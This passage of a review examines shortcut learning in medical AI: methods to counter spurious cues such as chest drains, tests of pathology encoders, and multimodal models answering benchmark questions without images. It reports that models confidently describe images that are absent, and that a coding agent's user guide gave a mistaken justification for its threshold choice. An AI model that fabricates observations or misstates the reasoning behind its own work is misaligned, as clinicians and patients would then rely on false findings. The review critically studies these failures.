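On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as the best method. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation seemed to help, but the score for rebalancing alone varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 0.09).

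Distance correlation without rebalancing barely helped on the X-rays. One likely reason is that disease and sex are correlated in the skewed training data, so the penalty applies even to a network that separates them perfectly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information version worked without rebalancing.

Removing more of the information about sex barely improved the network's predictions of the disease. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict sex from the disease part of the X-ray network's summary with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%, close to guessing, but raised the AUC for the disease by only 0.01.

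These tests involved one cue at a time. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual-information penalty to several cues at once. One task was to predict age group from brain scans, with sex and the study that supplied the scan as cues. The other was to predict fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, with sex and age as cues. Each cue matched the label in 90% of the training images. The table gives accuracy on images where both correlations were reversed.

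| Training method | Brain scans | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 42.6% |
| Penalty for one cue | 45.7% | 51.0% |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% | 70.3% |
| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 70.4% |

The one-cue models reached 87.2% on X-rays where the correlations still held but did no better than guessing where they didn't, so they had probably relied on the cue that the penalty didn't cover. Rebalancing again performed almost as well as the specialised method, but it had to equalise eight groups, one for each combination of the two cues and the disease label, which enlarged the brain-scan training set by 224%. MIMM-X was sensitive to its settings. Without the component that balances the different losses, its accuracy on the reversed brain scans was 33.2%.

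### No cue labels in training

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, tried to find the conflicting cases without labelling the cue. Their procedure has two stages.

1. Train an ordinary model, with some restraint on how closely it fits the data, and list the training images it misclassifies.
2. Train a second model that minimises (loss on the other images) + λ × (loss on the listed images), with λ greater than 1.

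The method assumes that the first model learns the cue before the core feature, so that its mistakes are mostly conflicting cases. The theoretical work on training order supports this assumption when the cue is strong. The assumption is less plausible when many labels are wrong, as with the drain-free images labelled as collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14. A first model that detects drains would classify all these images as healthy, and the second stage would give extra weight to the mislabelled images as well as the genuine conflicting cases.

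Just Train Twice still needs some cue labels. Developers have to choose λ and decide when to stop the first stage, and Liu and colleagues allow a small validation set with cue labels for making these choices.

### Cue labels for some images

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left most of the network alone. Their method, deep feature reweighting, starts with an ordinary trained network and freezes everything except the last layer. Developers then fit a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. If h(x) is the frozen list of features for image x, they choose the weights w that minimise

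average loss of w · h(x) over the balanced set.

Retraining the last layer can only work if the model has already learned the core feature in ordinary training but gives it too little weight. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

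Kina and Petersen also left the features alone, and corrected the model's scores instead. Suppose 75% of patients with a chest drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. If the lungs on an image give no evidence either way, a model that has learned these rates will give it a score of 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. The correction is

corrected odds = (odds from the model's score) / (odds of disease in that drain group).

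This gives 3/3 = 1 for the patient with a drain and (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 for the other patient, so both scores become 0.5. In practice, Kina and Petersen used validation images to fit a separate correction for each drain group.

The correction raised the ordinary network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on the 50 test images where drain and disease conflicted, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on the 50 where they agreed. The correction is meant to shift whole groups, not reorder patients within them, so the original scores must have contained some information about the lungs. This supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining, although that method reached only 0.45 on the conflicting images. For two large pretrained networks, the correction seems to have been too strong, as their AUC was 0.87 and 0.89 on the conflicting images but only 0.76 and 0.73 on the others.

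A hospital using this correction must know whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen's drain classifier had an AUC of 0.84, but it was tested on only 60 images, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.74 to 0.94. In the example above, if the classifier missed a drain, the correction would multiply the odds by three instead of dividing them by three, a ninefold error. Kina and Petersen discarded images on which the classifier was uncertain, but a hospital would have to assess those patients too.

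Other methods use a few cue labels to guess the rest. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a model to predict the groups and then applies group DRO. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) guesses the cue labels without training an extra model. An expert picks ten images for each combination of disease and cue, 40 in all. An existing image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers average the lists separately for images with and without the cue. Every other image gets the cue label of the average closer to its own list.

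SpurCon then trains a small additional network to give similar summaries to images with the same diagnosis. The training most strongly encourages similarity between images of the same patient that differ in the cue, such as X-rays taken before and after doctors inserted a drain. Nadir and colleagues tested SpurCon on CheXpert X-rays, with collapsed lung as the disease and any medical device as the cue, and on skin photographs, with skin cancer as the disease and a ruler as the cue. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

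| Method | X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Same classifier, reweighted with the guessed cue labels | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On the X-rays, simple reweighting accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining used a different network, pretrained on everyday photographs, so their lower scores may not be due to the methods themselves. The 0.0% for skin photographs is also a poor measure of reliance on rulers. Fewer than 2% of those images show cancer, so the ordinary classifier could reach its overall accuracy of 98.2% by calling nearly all of them benign.

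The guessed labels are less reliable than their AUC of 97.3% on CheXpert suggests. In the training and validation images, nearly all patients with a collapsed lung had a device and nearly all the others did not, so guessing "device" for every collapsed lung and "no device" for the rest would give an AUC of about 97.4%. According to CheXpert's own device labels, 690 of the collapsed-lung images had no device, but SpurCon's procedure assigned only 307 to that group, so it mislabelled at least 383 of the images that matter most. Reweighting still helped, presumably because enough of the remaining images were real conflicting cases.

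### A coding agent and a clinician

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) gave the technical work to a coding agent, a version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 that writes and runs its own programs. A clinician asked for a model to detect collapsed lungs and warned that it might rely on chest drains. The training images came from ChestX-ray14, which has no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset, and the clinician agreed.

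The detector found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. The agent used the detector's predictions to balance the training groups and to train the diagnostic model adversarially, so that its features would contain less information about drains. The agent also blended training images together and softened their labels, which are two general techniques against overfitting.

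The partial correlation used to measure the model's dependence on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no effect. The AUC for patients without drains rose in every collection tested, for example from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya and from 0.817 to 0.861 on the public SIIM-ACR collection.

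These results are encouraging because the improvement held at hospitals that contributed no training data. But the same detector labeled the drains for both training and testing, and nobody checked its labels by hand. If the detector misses a certain type of drain, the model could still rely on that type and the test wouldn't show it. The agent also made several changes together, so the comparison can't show which one helped.

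The clinician's warning was essential because it defined the goal. A person also needed to check the result. At the default threshold, the model finds about 60% of collapsed lungs and clears 84% of patients without one. In its user guide, the agent justified favouring specificity by saying that a missed collapsed lung is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favour sensitivity.

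### Complete confounding

Rebalancing gives every group the same total weight. With four groups, each image in group g gets a weight of

(total number of images) / (4 × number of images in group g).

In the invented table, each of the ten pneumonia patients without a marker counts 25 times. If there were none, the formula would divide by zero, and no weight could help because there would be no images to apply it to.

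The other methods also fail because the marker matches the label in every training case. Group DRO can compare only the groups present in the data, and a model that follows the marker makes no errors in either of them. The first model in Just Train Twice can also follow the marker without error, which leaves no misclassified cases to emphasize when training the second. Developers can't assemble the balanced set that last-layer retraining needs. Kina and Petersen's correction would divide by odds that are infinite for patients with the marker and zero for the rest. A disentanglement penalty can force two parts of a network to differ, but the labels can't be used to determine which part describes the disease.

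Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used a different diagnosis to supply the information missing from their training data. They took X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and selected training data in which heart failure coincided perfectly with an attribute, such as being 63 or older. The validation data had the same perfect correlation, but in the 111-patient test set, heart failure was unrelated to the attribute.

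They first trained a network on two large public X-ray collections, then trained it to detect pneumonia in patients from their own hospital, among whom pneumonia was unrelated to the attribute. Finally, they froze the features and trained only the last layer on the confounded heart-failure data. The table gives the AUC for heart failure.

| Attribute confounded with heart failure | Ordinary training | Frozen features, public X-rays only | Frozen features, with pneumonia step |
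|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came from freezing features learned on the public collections. The pneumonia step added at most 0.06, which is small compared with the uncertainty (for age, the 95% interval was 0.73 to 0.92).

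The approach assumes that the two diseases share visible signs and that the last layer is too limited to rebuild the shortcut from the frozen features. The second assumption held only partly. In the experiment on sex, the model's heart-failure score predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.84, better than it predicted heart failure.

The first diagnosis also has to be reasonably free of the same cue. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by blurring the images slightly, by a different amount for each class. When the blur was easy to detect and was strongly correlated with pneumonia too, the method did little better than ordinary training.

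### Tuning and replacement cues

Most mitigation methods have settings to tune, such as λ. If the validation set has no cases where the cue and the correct label conflict, tuning would favour settings that preserve the shortcut. Developers who tune on conflicting cases are using information about the cue that they wouldn't have if they didn't suspect it.

| Experiment | What the method used about the cue | Conflicting cases in the validation data | Check for a replacement cue |
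|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Berens | A label for every image | About 5% | None |
| Fay and colleagues | Labels for two or three cues in every image | About 10% for each cue | One-cue models failed when a second cue was present |
| Kina and Petersen | Drain labels, mostly from a classifier | About 25%, used directly to fit the correction | None |
| Nadir and colleagues | 40 expert labels per dataset | About 2% on X-rays; worst-group accuracy decided when to stop training | None |
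| Zhao and colleagues | A clinician's warning and a drain detector | Present, but the paper doesn't give the tuning measure for this task | Tests at other hospitals and maps of the regions used |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No labels, but a second diagnosis unrelated to the cue | None | None; they tested one cue at a time |

In all six experiments, the researchers knew the cue before they began. Jabbour and colleagues came closest to the situation of developers who don't know it, because they tuned without any cases in which the cue conflicted with the correct label.

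There is little evidence on whether models trained not to use one shortcut switch to another. Zhao and colleagues found that the peak of their model's saliency map fell inside the collapsed area far more often than expected by chance, about 18 times as often on SIIM-ACR. This makes it less likely that the model switched entirely to another cue, but it can't exclude a cue inside the lungs or one that affects the whole image. Müller and Berens acknowledge that controlling one cue doesn't rule out others, and the COVID-19 models that did no better after cropping are an example.

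### The cost compared with better data

These experiments need little computing time. Müller and Berens's X-ray networks trained in under an hour on one graphics processor, and the coding agent was allowed about 30 processor-hours for a complete project. SpurCon took about eight minutes on the skin photographs, compared with 46 for Just Train Twice.

Finding conflicting cases takes more work. SpurCon's 40 labels must include ten healthy patients with a device and ten patients with a collapsed lung and no device. At the rates in its CheXpert data, an expert without device labels would have to look through about 800 healthy images to find ten with a device, and about 240 images of collapsed lungs to find ten without one. But recognising a device is much easier than diagnosing a disease, and the drain labels that the coding agent used came from non-experts.

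Reweighting also can't add information about patients who are missing from the data. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 119 for the invented table after rebalancing. The 1,000 reweighted X-rays therefore carry about as much information as 120 X-rays with 30 in each cell. Finding 30 pneumonia patients without a marker would take about 3,000 X-rays from the original two hospitals, but only 300 from a hospital with the same disease rate and no markers. That hospital would also need to supply X-rays of healthy patients, or its image style would become a new cue.

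Better data can also remove cues that nobody has identified. DeGrave and colleagues improved their COVID-19 network by replacing the negative images, without labeling any cue. None of the reweighting methods could have corrected the original dataset, because it had no conflicting cases.

Collecting new data isn't always possible. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a hospital may have a trained model but no access to its training data, or too few patients to resample. Retraining the last layer or correcting the model's scores may then be the only practical option, and the hospital still needs some of its own cases where the shortcut and the correct label disagree to check whether the fix worked.

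## Tests of large pretrained and multimodal models

A hospital with few labelled images can start from an *encoder*, a network already trained to turn images into features. Encoders learn from large collections without expert diagnoses, for example by matching X-rays to their reports. The hospital then needs labels only to train a small classifier on the encoder's features, but those features may capture spurious cues as well as signs of disease.

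### How a probe picks up a cue

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. As in last-layer retraining, developers keep the features h(x) frozen and fit only the weights w and the constant b in

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b)).

With 2,048 features, that makes 2,049 numbers to learn, whereas the encoder itself may contain tens of millions.

Pretraining encourages an encoder to keep features that help with the pretraining task, whether or not a later user will consider them spurious. A scanner's colours help to tell one image from another, and a chest drain helps to match an X-ray to a report that mentions it. If the drain feature correlates with the label in the hospital's few labelled cases, the probe gives it weight, as did the linear classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed. Freezing the encoder stops it from learning new cues but doesn't remove those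 its features already contain.

### Chest X-rays in MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested an encoder trained on chest X-rays and reports. They attached 17 probes to it, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end, and trained only the probes. The tasks were to detect collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14, and collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts in PadChest.

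On ChestX-ray14, the final probe had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for images without one. This is weak evidence that the probe used drains as a shortcut. A probe that only detected drains would have an AUC of 0.5 within each group and a higher AUC on the pooled images, but here the pooled AUC was no higher than the AUC for images with a drain. Drains were also a weak cue in these data. According to the drain labels, 63% of the test images with a collapsed lung and 46% of the others had a drain, so detecting drains alone would give an AUC of only 0.59.

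The drain labels are doubtful because a neural network supplied them for all images without a collapsed lung. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

Pedersen and colleagues also tracked each probe's confidence, the distance between its predicted probability and 0.5. For patients with a collapsed lung, confidence rose sharply from the 13th block. Earlier experiments had found the same late rise for small planted cues such as a red square, so they interpret it as a sign that the model relies on drains. But confidence also rose for patients without drains, and an encoder may need its later layers to recognise a real collapsed lung too.

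The PadChest results point more clearly to a shortcut. Philips machines took about half of the test images but 78 of the 82 that showed a collapsed lung, so ranking images by manufacturer alone gives an AUC of 0.73. The probe's AUC was 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on the other manufacturer's and 0.875 on both together. To reach the pooled figure, the probe must have ranked Philips patients with a collapsed lung above healthy patients from the other manufacturer at least 94% of the time, but it ranked them above healthy Philips patients only 80% of the time. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network showed the same pattern across hospitals. The 94% estimate is rough because there are few positive cases, and patients scanned on Philips machines may have looked more ill for other reasons.

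### Hospital and scanner signatures in tissue slides

Tissue slides differ in colour and texture depending on which laboratory stained them and which scanner digitised them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 small tissue patches from five medical centres and five cancer types. A linear probe on one of them, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

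To compare the two kinds of information, they took the 50 patches whose features were most similar to those of a given patch, and calculated, over all patches,

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre).

If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only one encoder, Virchow2, scored above 1 (1.2). Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than its predecessor (0.84).

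De Jong and colleagues also linked the centre to classification errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had voted for a wrong cancer type. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% did among the closest neighbours. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, though it applies to a method that uses all features equally. A trained probe could give the centre less weight if its labelled cases included enough conflicting ones.

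Such cases can be hard to find. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. The code therefore identifies the diagnosis. Some institutions supplied slides of several cancers under different codes, and de Jong and colleagues chose their five centres from these institutions.

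Pretraining on more data seems to make pathology encoders more robust, but not robust enough. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 encoders on data from 34 centres and found weaknesses in all of them. Robustness correlated with the amount of training data at 0.692, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Encoder size matters less, since mid-sized encoders withstood image changes about as well as larger ones in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026).

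Centres differ in their patients as well as their equipment. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five machines. They ran 14 encoders on the images and trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. The AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted.

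A uniform shift in scores has this effect, as in the earlier comparison of patient groups. If a scanner adds the same vector s to the features of every image, every score w · h(x) + b changes by w · s. When w · s equals 1, a predicted probability of 40% becomes 64%, which moves the patient above a 50% threshold.

None of the 14 encoders was reliably robust. The two trained on images with text were less affected by the scanner, but they were not among the best at the prediction tasks. Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between robustness and an encoder's size, age or amount of training data, which partly conflicts with the correlation Kömen and colleagues found. However, Kömen and colleagues varied the whole medical centre, while Thiringer and colleagues varied only the scanner.

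Developers can reduce the scanner's influence without using any diagnoses. *Contrastive fine-tuning* describes training an encoder to give similar features to the same piece of tissue under different stains and scanners. Another method, in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), raised the average robustness index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87 on Kömen and colleagues' benchmark and also improved performance on other tasks. But this kind of training works only for cues that developers already know about and can vary.

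### Questions with the image removed

Multimodal models accept images and text together and answer questions in words. A user needs no labels to get an answer, so most evidence of the models' abilities comes from public question sets called benchmarks. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the scores when the images are missing.

The researchers first wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them with no image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model described the missing image, without expressing any doubt, more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that a brain scan showed an acute stroke, though no scan was attached. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described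 missing images this way 90% to 100% of the time. If an upload fails, a patient could therefore receive a diagnosis based on no image. The companies' ordinary chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces used in the tests.

The researchers then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The table gives accuracy for three of the models on three benchmarks. The figures without images are calculated from Asadi and colleagues' counts of correct answers.

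| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

Without images, Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55% of its accuracy on these benchmarks. These figures conflict with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

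The share of accuracy a model keeps without images also depends on how easy the answers are to guess. VQA-RAD, another of the benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy, even though it gets no information from the text. Random guessing on MicroVQA's five-option questions would score 20%, so GPT-5.1's 43.8% without images shows that the text contains useful clues.

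The strongest evidence of such clues in the text comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in pretraining.

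The small model could learn from 100,000 examples how the questions were written and which answers tended to be correct, and the test questions came from the same source. Radiologists answering from the images had no such preparation, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is a better radiologist. The result is an extreme case of a high internal score obtained through a shortcut, so a high score on ReXVQA alone doesn't establish that a model reads X-rays.

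### Telling a model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in 23 when the image was silently omitted, higher in five when it was told to guess, and the same in two.

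Compared with the ordinary test, silent omission changes only the image, while the guessing prompt also changes the instructions. A model told to guess may reason more cautiously from the facts in the question. Without that instruction, it may describe a typical image for the question and then answer as if the description were evidence. Asadi and colleagues suggest that this lets a model use patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports the idea that models learn such patterns from public data.

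The explanation remains uncertain because the comparison covers only one model and the researchers did not examine its internal activity. Even so, designers who filter questions by prompting a model to guess may keep many that the model can answer without the image under ordinary test conditions.

### Matched repairs in MedQA-MM

Removing the image shows that the text contains clues, but not which ones. Wang and colleagues looked for specific clues in 7,706 medical questions from six existing datasets. They averaged accuracy across 13 set-ups of openly available models.

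| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Random guessing would score about 22%. The options alone therefore add about eight points, the question text adds another 24, and the image adds nine more. These steps don't measure how much each input matters in general, because the image would add more if models received it before the text, as the gap between the third and last rows shows. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, scored 73.3% with all the inputs and about 61.6% without the image.

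Wang and colleagues sort the evidence about a suspected clue into four levels.

1. A *screened candidate* is a question in which software or a language model has flagged a possible clue.
2. An *ablation-supported* candidate is one that models can still answer from part of the input, such as the options alone.
3. A *repair-supported* candidate is one where models answer differently after an edit removes the clue but keeps the medical content and the correct answer.
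4. An *expert-validated* candidate is one where medical experts agree that the edited question is still sound and the clue is weaker.

One clue was the length of the correct option, since question writers tend to word the right answer more carefully. The correct option was the longest in 1,664 questions. GPT-5.4 rewrote wrong options to make them longer, which produced 306 usable pairs of original and edited questions. The team built two smaller sets in the same way and tested 17 model set-ups on all three.

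| Clue removed | Pairs | Average change in accuracy | Change for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −1.8 |
| Only the correct option specifies a location, direction or similar detail | 101 | −4.77 | −0.5 |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.50 | −1.4 |

Lengthening a wrong option might also make it more convincing, which would make the question harder for reasons unrelated to length. Two checks address this. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the other wrong options 2.87 points less often, so the edit didn't increase errors of every kind. In a reverse test using only the options, shortening the correct answer made models choose it 6.79 points less often. Wang and colleagues accept that changes in plausibility may still contribute.

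For GPT-5.4, the intervals for all three changes include zero, while the small model Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points when the length clue was removed. Stronger models may depend less on these clues, although GPT-5.4 also wrote the edits, so its result is less independent. Stronger models may also depend less on marks on the images. Removing arrows and circles from 200 images changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 0.05 points but lowered the accuracy of its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, by 3.55 points.

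Experts checked only samples, which limited their workload, and judged 142 of 150 edited sets of answer options medically valid. The method could suit other fields with few experts, because most of the work is generating and testing edits, and the original correct answer still applies.

### A flawed test and a flawed model

Suppose the text points to the right answer for 70 of 100 questions. One model uses the image whenever it has one and gets 90 right, while another ignores the image and gets 70. With the images removed, both get 70. A high score without images is therefore evidence that the test is flawed, but it doesn't show that a model ignores images when it has them. The two models differ only on the 30 questions where the text points to a wrong answer, which are the conflicting cases.

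Asadi and colleagues tried to isolate such questions by discarding every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This left 23% to 26% of each benchmark. Not all the discarded questions contained clues, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, which is below chance. The text may still have led it to wrong answers, but the filter also keeps questions that are very hard or have a wrong answer key.

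Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions they selected and repaired to require the image. Average accuracy fell to 5.21% with text only and 12.33% with options only, but it was just 26.59% with all inputs. They classified 70 errors made on the set during its development and attributed 29 to faults in the question or the data, the most common cause. A low score is therefore weak evidence against a model until experts have checked the questions.

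Researchers can test the model instead of the benchmark by replacing the image with a different one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) applied this test to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Two of the versions had been trained further on medical data with rewards only for correct final answers, one on text alone and the other on text with images.

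| Version | Accuracy with the right image | With a blank image | Answers that changed with a random other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Trained on text with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 39.8% |

The version trained with images was the most accurate but changed its answers least often when it received the wrong image. Zafar and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct answers taught it to rely less on images. But an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the image, so their claim that 60.2% of its answers ignored the image entirely doesn't follow. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both the right and the wrong image show a normal liver, a model that reads every scan correctly will give the same answer twice.

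In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models while the image was present. They labelled an answer suspicious if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. In matched pairs of suspicious and other answers, linear probes on the models' main internal activity identified the suspicious ones with 57% to 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But a model that reads the image correctly can also give the answer the text suggests, so the label doesn't establish that the model didn't use the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues treat the label as only a stand-in for what they want to measure.

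None of these studies tested the companies' current flagship models. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4. The drop in image-free accuracy from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro shows how much the figures can change between versions. Anyone with access to a new model can repeat the image-removal test using the benchmark's existing answers. A conclusive test of whether the model uses the image takes more work, because each question needs a second image that an expert has confirmed changes the correct answer.

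## Evidence from clinical use: approval, monitoring and trials

Most of the shortcuts described so far were in research models. A few were in commercial products, including two smartphone apps for skin cancer and the melanoma network tested with surgical ink. But researchers found these shortcuts by experimenting on photographs, so the results don't show how many patients were misdiagnosed. Evidence about real care has to come from manufacturers' tests, hospital records and clinical trials.

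### What manufacturers report to the regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, with a summary document for each. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology.

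| What the public documents report | Devices | Share of all 903 |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| That there was no such study | 218 | 24.1% |
| Nothing either way | 180 | 19.9% |
| A prospective study without randomisation | 41 | 4.5% |
| A randomised study | 12 | 1.3% |
| Separate information for men and women | 145 | 16.1% |
| Separate information by age | 117 | 13.0% |

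A *prospective* study enrols new patients instead of reusing old records. The true number of prospective studies may be higher, because the documents don't give the design of 259 of the 505 studies. External tests are harder to count, but *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, reports that comparatively few commercial products have peer-reviewed external validation.

Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Only 30% of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. This difference doesn't show that the lack of a reported study led to recalls, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the rest, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

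In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for registered trials of every AI medical device authorised by December 5, 2025, and linked 34 devices to a trial. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness, while 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Nine reported results by subgroup.

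These counts are probably too low. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, which manufacturers prepare before authorisation, so they could easily have missed later trials. None of the trials they list took place solely in one country outside the United States, so they seem to have missed MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening. MASAI is in the same trial register, and its software, Transpara, has FDA authorisation according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. But a few missing trials would not change the conclusion that most authorised devices have no published evidence of benefit to patients.

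### A sepsis model that followed doctors' orders

The clearest evidence of a shortcut in routine care comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses hospital records instead of images. It estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 20 minutes so that doctors can be warned early. More than half of American hospitals use it, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

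Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the sepsis warnings came before doctors suspected sepsis. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
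|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, 5% of the model's alerts were correct, about what a hospital would get by choosing patients at random. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues suggest that the model, which includes antibiotics among its inputs, partly detects the doctors' suspicion. An antibiotic order would then be a cue much like a chest drain, because both appear after a doctor has recognised the problem.

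The shortcut doesn't explain the whole drop. Less information is available about a patient early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. For comparison, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs and patient history but no orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's drop therefore came from its use of orders, but this estimate is rough because the two models also differ in other ways.

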